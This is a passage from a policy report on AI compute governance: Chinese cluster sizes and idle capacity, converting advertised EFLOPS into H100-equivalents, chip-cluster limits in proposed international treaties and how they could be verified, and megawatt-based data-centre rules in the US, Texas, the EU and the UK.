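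- The manufacturer Sugon unveiled the hardware of its Sugon 8000 in October. Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, describe it as "capable of supporting" more than 100,000 Chinese cards, which is a design limit and not a count of cards installed.
- Huawei said in September that customers had more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of racks that works as one machine. At up to 384 chips each, these could contain 384,000 chips, but spread over many sites.
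- A computing park in western China has a new hall for 100,000 Chinese cards, but less than 20% of its racks are in use, according to the commentary account Saige Dadao (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*. If cards are spread evenly across the racks, the hall has fewer than 20,000.

Liu's institute expects a single Chinese cluster to pass 100,000 cards between 2026 and 2030, which suggests that its researchers did not think any had by November.

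### Converting EFLOPS into H100s

The speed of the HL200, a Chinese chip made by Zhongcheng Hualong, depends heavily on numerical precision. AsiaAI.FYI's *Zhongcheng Hualong's 10K-Card AI Cluster* (2026) lists it as 0.5 PFLOPS at 16 bits, 2 at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits. The company also offers a design for a 10,000-card cluster.

Suppose an operator built that cluster and advertised it at 20 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed gives:

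20 × 10^18 / (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 10,100 H100-equivalents

If the operator left out the precision, a reader might assume 16 bits, divide by 989 trillion and get 20,200. The operator could also describe the same cards as 5 or 40 EFLOPS.

| Precision | Advertised speed | H100-equivalents | If a reader assumes 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5 EFLOPS | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| 8-bit | 20 EFLOPS | 10,100 | 20,200 |
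| 4-bit | 40 EFLOPS | 10,100 (by TPP) | 40,400 |

The last row uses TPP because the H100 has no native 4-bit arithmetic. For training in 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster is equivalent to 5,100 H100s. A reader who saw only "40 EFLOPS" could overestimate it eightfold.

Huawei's marketing creates the same risk. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) lists a peak of 2 EFLOPS at 4 bits for the Ascend 950 Supernode. This figure is almost certainly for the 1,024-chip version shown in Jinan. If it were for 8,192 chips, each chip would be a quarter as fast at 4 bits as an H100 is at 16 bits. By TPP, 2 EFLOPS at 4 bits is equivalent to about 500 H100s, but a reader who assumed the figure was for 16 bits would calculate about 2,000.

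The headline of Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, lists a cluster of 15,488 Huawei chips at 120 EFLOPS without specifying the precision. That would equal 121,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit precision, 61,000 if it is for 8-bit, or 30,000 by TPP if it is for 4-bit. The 16-bit reading is implausible because each chip would be three times as fast as a GB300.

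### How much capacity is idle

MIIT reported that 71.4% of rack space in China's data centres was in use in June 2026, above the government's target of 60% for the end of 2025. This figure covers all kinds of data centres, and a rack counts as used even if its chips are idle.

CAICT measured use of the chips themselves and found that China's intelligent computing centres supplied 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. CAICT probably left out much of the country's capacity, though many commentators treat its figure as the national rate. About 434,000 cards running all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours, whereas the official total for June 2025 was equivalent to some 800,000 H100s, and US limits on chips sold to China mean that many of the cards were slower than an H100. The big internet companies' own clusters run at full load, according to Economic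 Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026). If CAICT omitted those clusters, the national rate is higher than 36.8%.

Industry estimates are lower still. Inspur's research institute puts average use at about 30%, and Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, puts it below 30%. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) explains Zhang's calculation:

useful output = advertised speed × 0.6 (efficiency) × 0.5 (load)

By Zhang's numbers, about half the computing power is idle. Huxiu puts the idle share at 70% because it misreads the formula. Only the second factor measures idleness, since even a busy chip runs below its peak speed.

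Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) distinguishes five measures that people call utilisation: racks filled, machines switched on, load on the chips, useful training work and paid use. It also criticises a widely shared estimate, cited by JPMorgan, that up to 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle. Its objection is that the figure mixes AI centres with ordinary ones.

### Many small centres

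China's computing capacity is spread across many centres, most of them small. Saige Dadao, citing the National Data Administration, reports more than 500 intelligent computing centres in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 under construction or planned. Dividing the official total of 2,185 EFLOPS among 500 centres gives an average of 4.4 EFLOPS each, equivalent to about 4,400 H100s. Only about one centre in ten has 10,000 cards.

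Some smaller centres are busier than larger ones. In the commentary *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, Guo (2026) estimates that server utilisation is 25–40% in 10,000-card clusters, compared with 60–85% in the best centres with around 1,000 cards. Most state-owned or western centres of that smaller size reach only 25–45%. Guo says centres with NVIDIA or Huawei chips have more customers than they can serve, while many with lesser-known brands are idle because the software for those chips is poor.

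Location is another problem. Guo cites market estimates that western China has 32.6% of the country's intelligent computing power but only about 11% of the demand. Signals from some regions take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, too slow for services that must respond almost instantly.

China therefore has both a shortage and a surplus. Economic Daily reports that a leading AI company stopped accepting new subscribers because it was running out of computing power. Saige Dadao estimates that Chinese factories can make only 2.6 million of the 4.2 million AI chips that domestic buyers want each year.

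Saige Dadao attributes much of the idle capacity to the way local governments measure success. They set targets for investment, racks and PFLOPS, and a new centre adds to all three whether or not it has customers.

### The official response

The planning commission said in June 2026 that it would pay more attention to matching supply with demand, and that market forces would play the decisive role. It wants a national network that can monitor computing centres and direct work to those with spare capacity. ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) cites Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, as saying that about 70% of China's computing resources are already in a live database.

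A shared network could help small customers find unused chips, but it would not turn hundreds of small centres into one large cluster. Guo points out that work spread across chips from different makers loses much of its efficiency.

The government's main restriction on new building, the 50% rule of 2024, is based on how many racks hold servers, so a city can pass by installing servers that nobody uses.

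Approval based on customers would be harder to game. In September 2026, Securities Times reported in *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存 新一轮算网建设建立风控闭环* that new projects now need existing customer orders and a professional operator, but it did not identify a published rule. Economic Daily proposes a similar requirement and suggests subsidising users instead of builders. Guangzhou already subsidises users with up to 100 million yuan a year in vouchers for renting computing power.

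## Cluster limits in proposed international agreements

A country's limits on its own AI facilities do not prevent other countries from building larger ones, so several researchers and campaigners have proposed agreements under which governments would monitor or restrict AI facilities everywhere. Most of these researchers and campaigners fear that a company or state will build an AI system that people cannot control. The proposed limits range from 16 H100s to about 100,000.

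Like national regulators, proposed international agreements focus on chips. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that outsiders can monitor computing hardware more easily than data or algorithms.

### A limit of 16 H100s

The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto.

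The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. In figures, the limits are 15,824 teraFLOPS at 16 bits (or 253,184 TPP) and 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one cluster if they meet any of three tests:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
- they are networked to work on a job together.

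Under the proposed agreement, hardware counts as a cluster if it passes any one of the tests, whereas Biden's reporting order required it to pass all of them. Two distant sites that train a model together would count as one cluster, which closes a gap in the order. However, the location test is very broad. Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. On a literal reading, these would count even if they belonged to three unrelated companies and were not connected.

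The draft agreement would give governments 120 days to find every covered cluster, bring it into a declared facility and register its chips. Inspectors would monitor these facilities continuously, and owners would need approval to move any chips. The draft sets no maximum size for a monitored facility, so a company could keep 100,000 H100s and run existing models on them. The owner of a few dozen H100s might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

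The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would separately ban further training of existing models that uses 10^23 FLOP or more. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, so a treaty could not take them back, but it could try to limit how much people improve them.

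### How the cluster limit supports the training limits

Inspectors cannot see what an unmonitored cluster is training. The cluster limit therefore has to be low enough that a banned run would take impractically long on any cluster below it. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s deliver:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, under which the same chips would be 2.5 times as fast.

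| Training total | Treatment in the draft | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring starts | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models starts | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training starts | 5 years | 2 years |

The faster assumptions are the better test because a treaty has to work against developers who use their chips efficiently. Even under those assumptions, reaching 10^24 would take two years. In a post explaining the thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks someone might detect it.

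The fit is much worse for training that starts from an existing model. An owner of 16 H100s could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit in 73 days without using a monitored facility. Someone who wanted a more capable model would probably start from a strong existing one, so this is the more likely way to break the treaty.

Newer chips also weaken the match between the cluster limits and the training limit. Four GB300s are below both the computing and the memory limit for clusters, and five exceed both. If a developer could train successfully in 4-bit arithmetic, four GB300s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 16 months. The draft adjusts for bit length when it measures clusters, by using TPP, but it counts a 4-bit operation in a training run as a full operation.

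Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly so that it wouldn't affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The network threshold of 25 gigabits per second is likewise above the speed of a home internet connection. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty body might have to cut the limit to eight, which would double all the times in the table.

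### Higher limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Two contain thresholds in operations per second. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would require licences from 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibit anything above 10^19 FLOP/s. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal would start regulation at 10^18 FLOP/s and prohibition at 10^20 FLOP/s.

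*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI development or deployment "large-scale" if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, but gives no exact figure.

The table converts each threshold into H100s at 16-bit precision. The last column shows how long a cluster of that size, running at 40% utilisation, would take to reach a training limit in the same proposal.

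| Threshold | H100s | Training limit in the same proposal | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 10^24 FLOP (banned) | 5 years |
| Miotti, licensing: 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | 8 years |
| Aguirre, regulation: 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 10^25 FLOP (regulated) | 9.5 months |
| Baker and colleagues, "large-scale" | Thousands | None | – |
| Miotti, prohibition: 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 10^27 FLOP (banned) | 8 years |
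| Aguirre, prohibition: 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 10^27 FLOP (banned) | 9.5 months |

Miotti's limits address the risk of a sudden attempt to build superintelligence. If the operator of the largest permitted cluster started a banned training run, governments would have years to notice and intervene. Miotti had already helped write a draft treaty, published in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision banned AI systems above a set amount of computation.

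ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, does not want to stop the construction of data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, its members Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres because it would not directly address the danger and would still allow someone to build dangerous AI. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence instead.

Aguirre proposes limits on both how fast an AI system runs and how much computation is used to train it. The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to a system in use, and is based on his view that people could not control a superintelligent system. It would do little to stop banned training, because a cluster of that speed could reach 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months. The separate cap on training is meant to prevent this, using chips that stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing their permission.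 Biden's executive order also used 10^20 FLOP/s, but for clusters that could train AI.

Whether a cluster exceeds a threshold also depends on the numerical precision at which its speed is measured. Aguirre's lower threshold is equivalent to the speed of 1,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but a single rack of 72 GB300s exceeds it in 4-bit arithmetic.

Baker and colleagues consider a different kind of agreement, in which countries might, for example, test whether a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Inspectors would need to know about the most advanced models and any mass deployment of them, but could ignore small projects. Three thousand H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the EU's threshold for models. The definition is deliberately vague so that it can change with the industry, and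 Baker and colleagues suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical.

### What inspectors could find

A treaty limit gives rival governments little reassurance unless they can check it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three problems:

- preventing monitored facilities from breaking the rules;
- making sure that newly made chips go to monitored facilities;
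- finding existing facilities that nobody has declared.

They conclude that as the size limit fell, finding undeclared facilities would become unworkable before monitoring known sites or tracking new chips did. Inspectors at a monitored site can watch each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power, whether the limit is 10,000 chips or 100. New chips are relatively easy to track because they depend on very few suppliers. For example, only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But an undeclared facility gets harder to distinguish from other buildings as it gets smaller.

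Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. Facilities of that size have large cooling plants that look out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller data centres use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels.

The number of sites to check also rises steeply as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power that 100 H100s draw.

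The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those was 3.2 megawatts, so the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

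As chips become more efficient, a fixed treaty limit in H100-equivalents would become harder to check by satellite each year. Ignoring cooling and other equipment, ten megawatts could supply up to 7,100 GB300s, which together equal about 18,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

Scher and colleagues largely agree about which clusters can be detected. They consider clusters of 100,000 H100s hard to hide and think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100. For small clusters, they would rely on domestic authorities, which can require owners to register chips, examine sales records and interview technicians. These methods work if a government wants to find the chips, but they give rival governments much less assurance if those rivals suspect it does not.

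The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, but satellites can spot only those with 10,000 or more, so they could miss clusters hundreds of times larger than the limit. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over three days and about 10^26 in a year. Satellites alone could therefore support a ban on training runs somewhere above 10^26 FLOP, but not one at 10^24.

The conclusion that detection fails first also depends on solving the other two problems, and Koopmanschap and Barten assume those solutions more than they demonstrate them. Ansari found that the technical tools most needed to verify a treaty, such as chips that securely count their own operations, are the least developed. Chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop secure chips and another four years to deploy them widely. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the data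 centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

Others are more hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of the paper's schemes would require specially made monitoring hardware in the data centres. The think tank IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without other countries' help, which might make undeclared sites easier to detect.

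If governments managed to track all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones mainly when the treaty began, because AI chips typically last only a few years and hidden clusters would gradually wear out. This is a reason to start tracking early, since every year without it adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

### Low limits and falling compute needs

The main argument for a low limit is that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. MIRI prefers a limit below the amount used to train current leading models because setting it too high might be an irreversible mistake.

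Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI says more recent data suggest a faster decline. Even at the threefold rate, if a treaty took two years to come into force, a run of 10^24 FLOP could by then produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier.

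A cluster limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep the same models out of reach:

time for the limit to fall from 10,000 H100s to 16 = ln(10,000 / 16) / ln 3 ≈ 5.9 years

In under six years, an unmonitored cluster would be able to achieve a capability that takes 10,000 H100s today. Two and a half years after that, a single H100 would be enough.

This argument supports starting with a low limit but also implies that no limit on hardware can work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues accept this and would ban research that makes AI training more efficient. They call the ban regrettable but necessary, because widely owned consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

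*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a milder remedy, in which an expert panel would meet regularly to revise the thresholds using a broad set of capability tests. If a new model matched an older one's results with less computation, the panel would lower the limit. Governments could use these revisions to decide when to act, but the revisions would not help them enforce a limit that had fallen below what they could detect.

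### High limits and the cost of monitoring

Baker and colleagues argue that a low limit would bring inspectors into smaller computing centres and perhaps even to consumer hardware. It would also require more precise methods, because inspectors often check a random sample of the work and estimate the rest, which makes a small violation hard to distinguish from measurement error. A limit of thousands of chips avoids both problems and leaves less room for government overreach.

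Scher and colleagues reply, correctly, that hardly any hobbyists own 16 H100s, but the limit would affect university departments and start-ups more. These can easily have three servers, and under the draft they would have to accept foreign inspectors or house their chips elsewhere. Remote access would reduce the burden, since many organisations already rent computing power from cloud companies, but those with confidential data might object.

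MIRI, which supports a low limit, concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and says it gave this little weight. One reader replied that superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, or about 28 hours on one H100 at full speed, and that governments should plan so that they don't have to enforce limits that low. Another pointed out that the proposed ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for models and a hundredth of California's, so politicians may dismiss it. MIRI agreed that political feasibility had probably determined the existing thresholds and said it had focused on safety.

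Supporters of a low limit can also reasonably argue that it would help even if it were hard to enforce. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in six days whether or not it is legal. Raising the limit to 10,000 H100s would legalize that cluster without making it any safer. Under the low limit, a whistleblower could report the cluster as a violation, and inspectors would have grounds to demand access.

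A high limit is easier to defend if the aim is to regulate advanced AI without halting it. Serving a model to millions of people takes many chips, so inspectors who monitored only large clusters would still see most mass deployment. But Baker and colleagues admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even when only a few people use it. They think security features in the chips, or devices that record the traffic between them, might eventually let inspectors verify smaller deployments.

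The right cluster limit for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence altogether depends mostly on how much training compute is dangerous, which nobody can yet estimate with confidence. A limit of thousands of chips is too high if MIRI is right to worry about training runs of 10^24 FLOP. Miotti's prohibition at 10,000 H100s looks more sensible if the danger begins only at 10^27 FLOP, because a cluster just below that limit would need eight years to complete such a run, and satellites could find most larger clusters.

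Scher and colleagues consider a compromise in which the limit falls in stages. Countries would declare all clusters above 100,000 H100s within ten days, those above 10,000 within the next 30 days, and then smaller ones as their intelligence agencies got better at finding them. But this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide their chips.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for staged limits. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests because they were hard to detect, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit them to 150 kilotons. A limit on chips could develop in the same way, but only if detection improved faster than the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model decreased.

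## Thresholds set in megawatts

Treaty limits on chips are still proposals, but many rules that already apply to AI data centres set thresholds by electrical power. Grid engineers call the power a customer draws a "load" and measure large loads in megawatts (millions of watts). The lowest threshold triggers an annual report, and the highest, which is a thousand times larger, is one of the criteria used in choosing which sites get government help.

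The last column of the table converts each threshold at 1,500 watts per H100, the power xAI's Colossus needed per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | What counts | Limited to AI? | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW | Installed IT power | No | 330 |
| US federal grid proposal, 2025 | Over 20 MW | Customer's demand | No | 13,300 |
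| Senator Warner's reporting bill, 2026 | 25 MW | Data centre's demand | No | 16,700 |
| US federal grid orders, 2026 | 50 MW | New customer's peak load at one site | No | 33,300 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Total load at one site | No | 50,000 |
| US permitting order, 2025 | Over 100 MW | New load dedicated to AI | Yes | 66,700 |
| UK AI Growth Zones | 500 MW | Power available to the zone | Yes | 333,000 |

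The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators of data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy performance every year. That threshold is low enough to include many sites with no AI chips. The UK government uses its much higher threshold to choose areas where it will help developers with planning and grid connections.

### Over 100 megawatts for AI

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), is the only American rule in the table intended to single out AI. It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation".

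A project above the threshold can get federal loans, grants or tax incentives, as well as faster permits and sites on federal land. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger an environmental review. None of this is guaranteed, because the order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

The order also lists a commitment of at least $500 million as a way to qualify, but on a literal reading this doesn't admit smaller data centres. The $500 million test applies only to Data Center Projects, which by definition exceed 100 megawatts, and to projects that supply them, such as power lines or chip factories. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $500 million bought about 16,000 chips, which need about 24 megawatts. A data centre of that size would not qualify, even though it meets the $500 million minimum.

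The word "dedicated" is also hard to apply to sites with mixed uses. If a new 150-megawatt campus uses half its power for AI and half for ordinary cloud services, only 75 megawatts count. The order provides no method for dividing a site's load, and operators can move the same chips between AI and other work. It is also unclear whether "simulation" means only simulation for AI or includes weather forecasting on a supercomputer.

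### The federal grid proceeding: from 20 megawatts to 50

In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, its public page on the proposal, describes large loads as generally above 20 megawatts.

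That figure never became a rule. Instead, FERC issued separate orders to six regional grid operators on 18 June 2026. The National Law Review describes these orders as the outcome of the proposal. In its order to PJM, which operates the largest US power market, FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak load of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts (*Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026). The order to California's grid operator begins its definition with the same words (*Order Instituting Proceeding*, 2026).

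FERC took its 50-megawatt threshold from public comments. The power companies DTE and ITC wanted a threshold between 50 and 100 megawatts, New Mexico's regulator proposed 50, and the Illinois attorney general supported 20 or 50. None of these figures came from an estimate of how much computing a site could do. Raising the threshold from 20 to 50 megawatts left out sites with up to 33,000 H100s.

The 50-megawatt definition is preliminary, and each operator may propose its own. FERC's concern is that a very large customer can disturb the voltage and frequency of the grid, and that other customers may end up paying for new lines if the project is never built. It therefore asked PJM to justify the absence of several requirements or propose them:

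- a non-refundable application fee, with financial commitments or milestones that get stricter as the study proceeds;
- disclosure of similar requests that the customer has made elsewhere;
- a study of the effects on the grid within 60 to 90 days;
- hourly forecasts of demand, and equipment that lets PJM disconnect the site remotely in an emergency.

All six operators filed proposals between 13 and 19 November 2026, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). New England's operator kept the 50-megawatt threshold but lowered the voltage test to 60 kilovolts. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) reports that applicants there would pay a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 deposit from June 2027.

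Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together within one year. Gayed says this is about twice as fast as PJM's current process. One year is about four times as long as the 90 days FERC had in mind for studying a load, although PJM's study would cover more.

Several grid operators offer "non-firm" service, under which they would cut a customer off when the wholesale price of electricity passes a set level. That level ranges from $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, which covers part of the central United States, to $250 in New England. These prices are low compared with what the electricity is worth to an AI company. One megawatt-hour runs about 667 H100s for an hour, so if an hour on one chip is worth $1, the company loses about $667 of computing for each megawatt-hour it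 gives up. Many AI companies would presumably prefer to run their own generators during a cut.

SPP's filing effectively contains another 50-megawatt threshold. Gayed reports that it would limit region-wide funding for grid upgrades to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The two limits are equal at 50 megawatts. A 200-megawatt site would be limited to the same $25 million, or $125,000 per megawatt.

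A larger load can also qualify for a faster study. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, proposed a 120-day study for loads above 200 megawatts that come with new generation in the same zone (Howland 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). This would give a developer planning 180 megawatts there a reason to request more than 200.

### Texas and its 75 megawatts

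Most of Texas is on its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with its own connection rules. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, required the state's utility commission to set standards for sites above 75 megawatts, or above a lower threshold if the commission finds one necessary. The commission's March 2026 draft kept the 75-megawatt threshold, according to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

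A customer above the threshold must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, prove that it controls the land and put up financial security. It must also tell the utility about any similar requests for service it has made in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one. If the customer has backup generators able to meet at least half its demand, ERCOT can order it to switch to them or cut its load when the grid is close to failing.

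When ERCOT has to impose blackouts, the law requires utilities to be able to cut off nearly any customer that connects at transmission voltage after 2025. This power is one of the law's strongest, and it applies to customers of any size, including those below the 75-megawatt threshold.

The commission adopted its final rule on 18 September 2026. It dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The fee would have been $50,000 per megawatt, or $3.75 million for a 75-megawatt site, according to *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026). Developers now pay a flat $100,000 to start a study. Their utility does not have to report unused capacity to ERCOT until they are two years behind schedule.

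These terms matter because developers' requests for power in Texas reached 438 gigawatts in June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centres (Walton, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, 2026). ERCOT will now study large projects in batches to see how each group would affect the grid. A project must first meet criteria for maturity and commitment (The Energy Mag, *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests*, 2026).

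In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre request in the Texas interconnection queue. Projects that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). According to Novaknown, Texas was pausing new data-centre connections when the commission adopted its rule. Unlike the 75-megawatt threshold, the audit applies specifically to data centres.

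### What counts as new load

The American rules differ on how they treat expansions. Suppose a 60-megawatt data centre adds 30 megawatts of AI chips. The Texas law covers expansions, and the total of 90 megawatts is above its threshold, so the new standards apply. Under Trump's order only the additional 30 megawatts count, so the site falls outside it. FERC's suggested definition refers to a new customer, so the site would apparently fall outside that too, unless PJM writes a broader one.

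A company that wants to avoid FERC's requirements could therefore try to start small and grow. Giving one campus several grid connections would not help, because FERC adds up the load behind all of them. Two separate 45-megawatt sites would both avoid the requirements, even if a fast data link connected them.

FERC's definition also leaves out data centres on a power plant's side of the grid connection, because FERC is dealing with those in another proceeding. A site that generated all its own power and had no grid connection would not need to apply.

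### Converting megawatts into chips

The conversion is a single multiplication:

facility power = number of chips × power per chip

Power per chip has to include the chip's share of the servers, network and cooling. At Colossus's 1,500 watts per chip, which is 2.14 times the H100's own maximum, 100 megawatts can run:

100,000,000 W / 1,500 W ≈ 66,700 H100s

A GB300 chip draws up to 1,400 watts. If supporting equipment brings the total to 3,000 watts per chip, a 100-megawatt site can run 33,300 chips. That power estimate is probably too high, because the GB300 comes in dense, liquid-cooled racks that should need less power for cooling. At 2,200 watts per chip, the same site could run 45,500.

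The table again assumes 250 kilowatts per rack of 72 Vera Rubin chips, including cooling. The last column uses EuroHPC JU's published scores.

| Chip | Power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, EU index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,500 W | 66,700 | 66,700 | 66,700 |
| GB300 | 3,000 W | 33,300 | 84,000 | 152,000 |
| Vera Rubin | 3,470 W | 28,800 | – | 209,000 |

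By the EU's index, a 100-megawatt site gains 85,000 H100-equivalents with the GB300 and another 57,000 with the Vera Rubin. The first gain is doubtful because the EU's own formula gives the GB300 a lower score, which would put the site at only 95,000 H100-equivalents. In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 does 2.5 times the work of the H100 but needs twice the power, so it does only 26% more work per megawatt.

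The long-run trend is steadier. Pilz and colleagues found that computation per watt grew 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, the computing power that a fixed number of megawatts can run doubles about every 2.4 years. A 100-megawatt threshold set in July 2025 would have to fall to about 42 megawatts by July 2028 to keep covering the same amount of computation.

Cooling affects how many chips a site can run on a given power connection. If two sites have identical chips, but one uses 10% more power than its computing equipment needs and the other uses 50% more, the first can run 36% more chips on the same connection.

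### Is power a good measure?

Power is hard to misstate for a site that is already running, because the utility meters it for billing. The company with 60,000 H100s could put itself above or below Biden's threshold by choosing a precision, but it would draw about 90 megawatts either way.

Grid operators also hear about a project early, since a developer has to request power before the site can open. But a request shows only what a developer hopes to build, so metered load is much stronger evidence for anyone using these thresholds to track AI. The roughly 390 gigawatts requested by data centres in the Texas queue would be enough to run 260 million H100s, about a hundred times the AI computing power China reported in September 2026. Even after data centres open, many initially draw far less power than they will at full size, PJM's transmission companies told FERC.

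Megawatt thresholds do not distinguish AI from other uses of electricity. Senate Bill 6 never mentions AI or data centres, and it also affects cryptocurrency miners and manufacturers, as the lawyer Tsveklova points out in *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers*. This standard objection has less force for new sites than for old ones. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of those. A new 100-megawatt customer there is very likely to be a data centre, though not necessarily one that runs AI.

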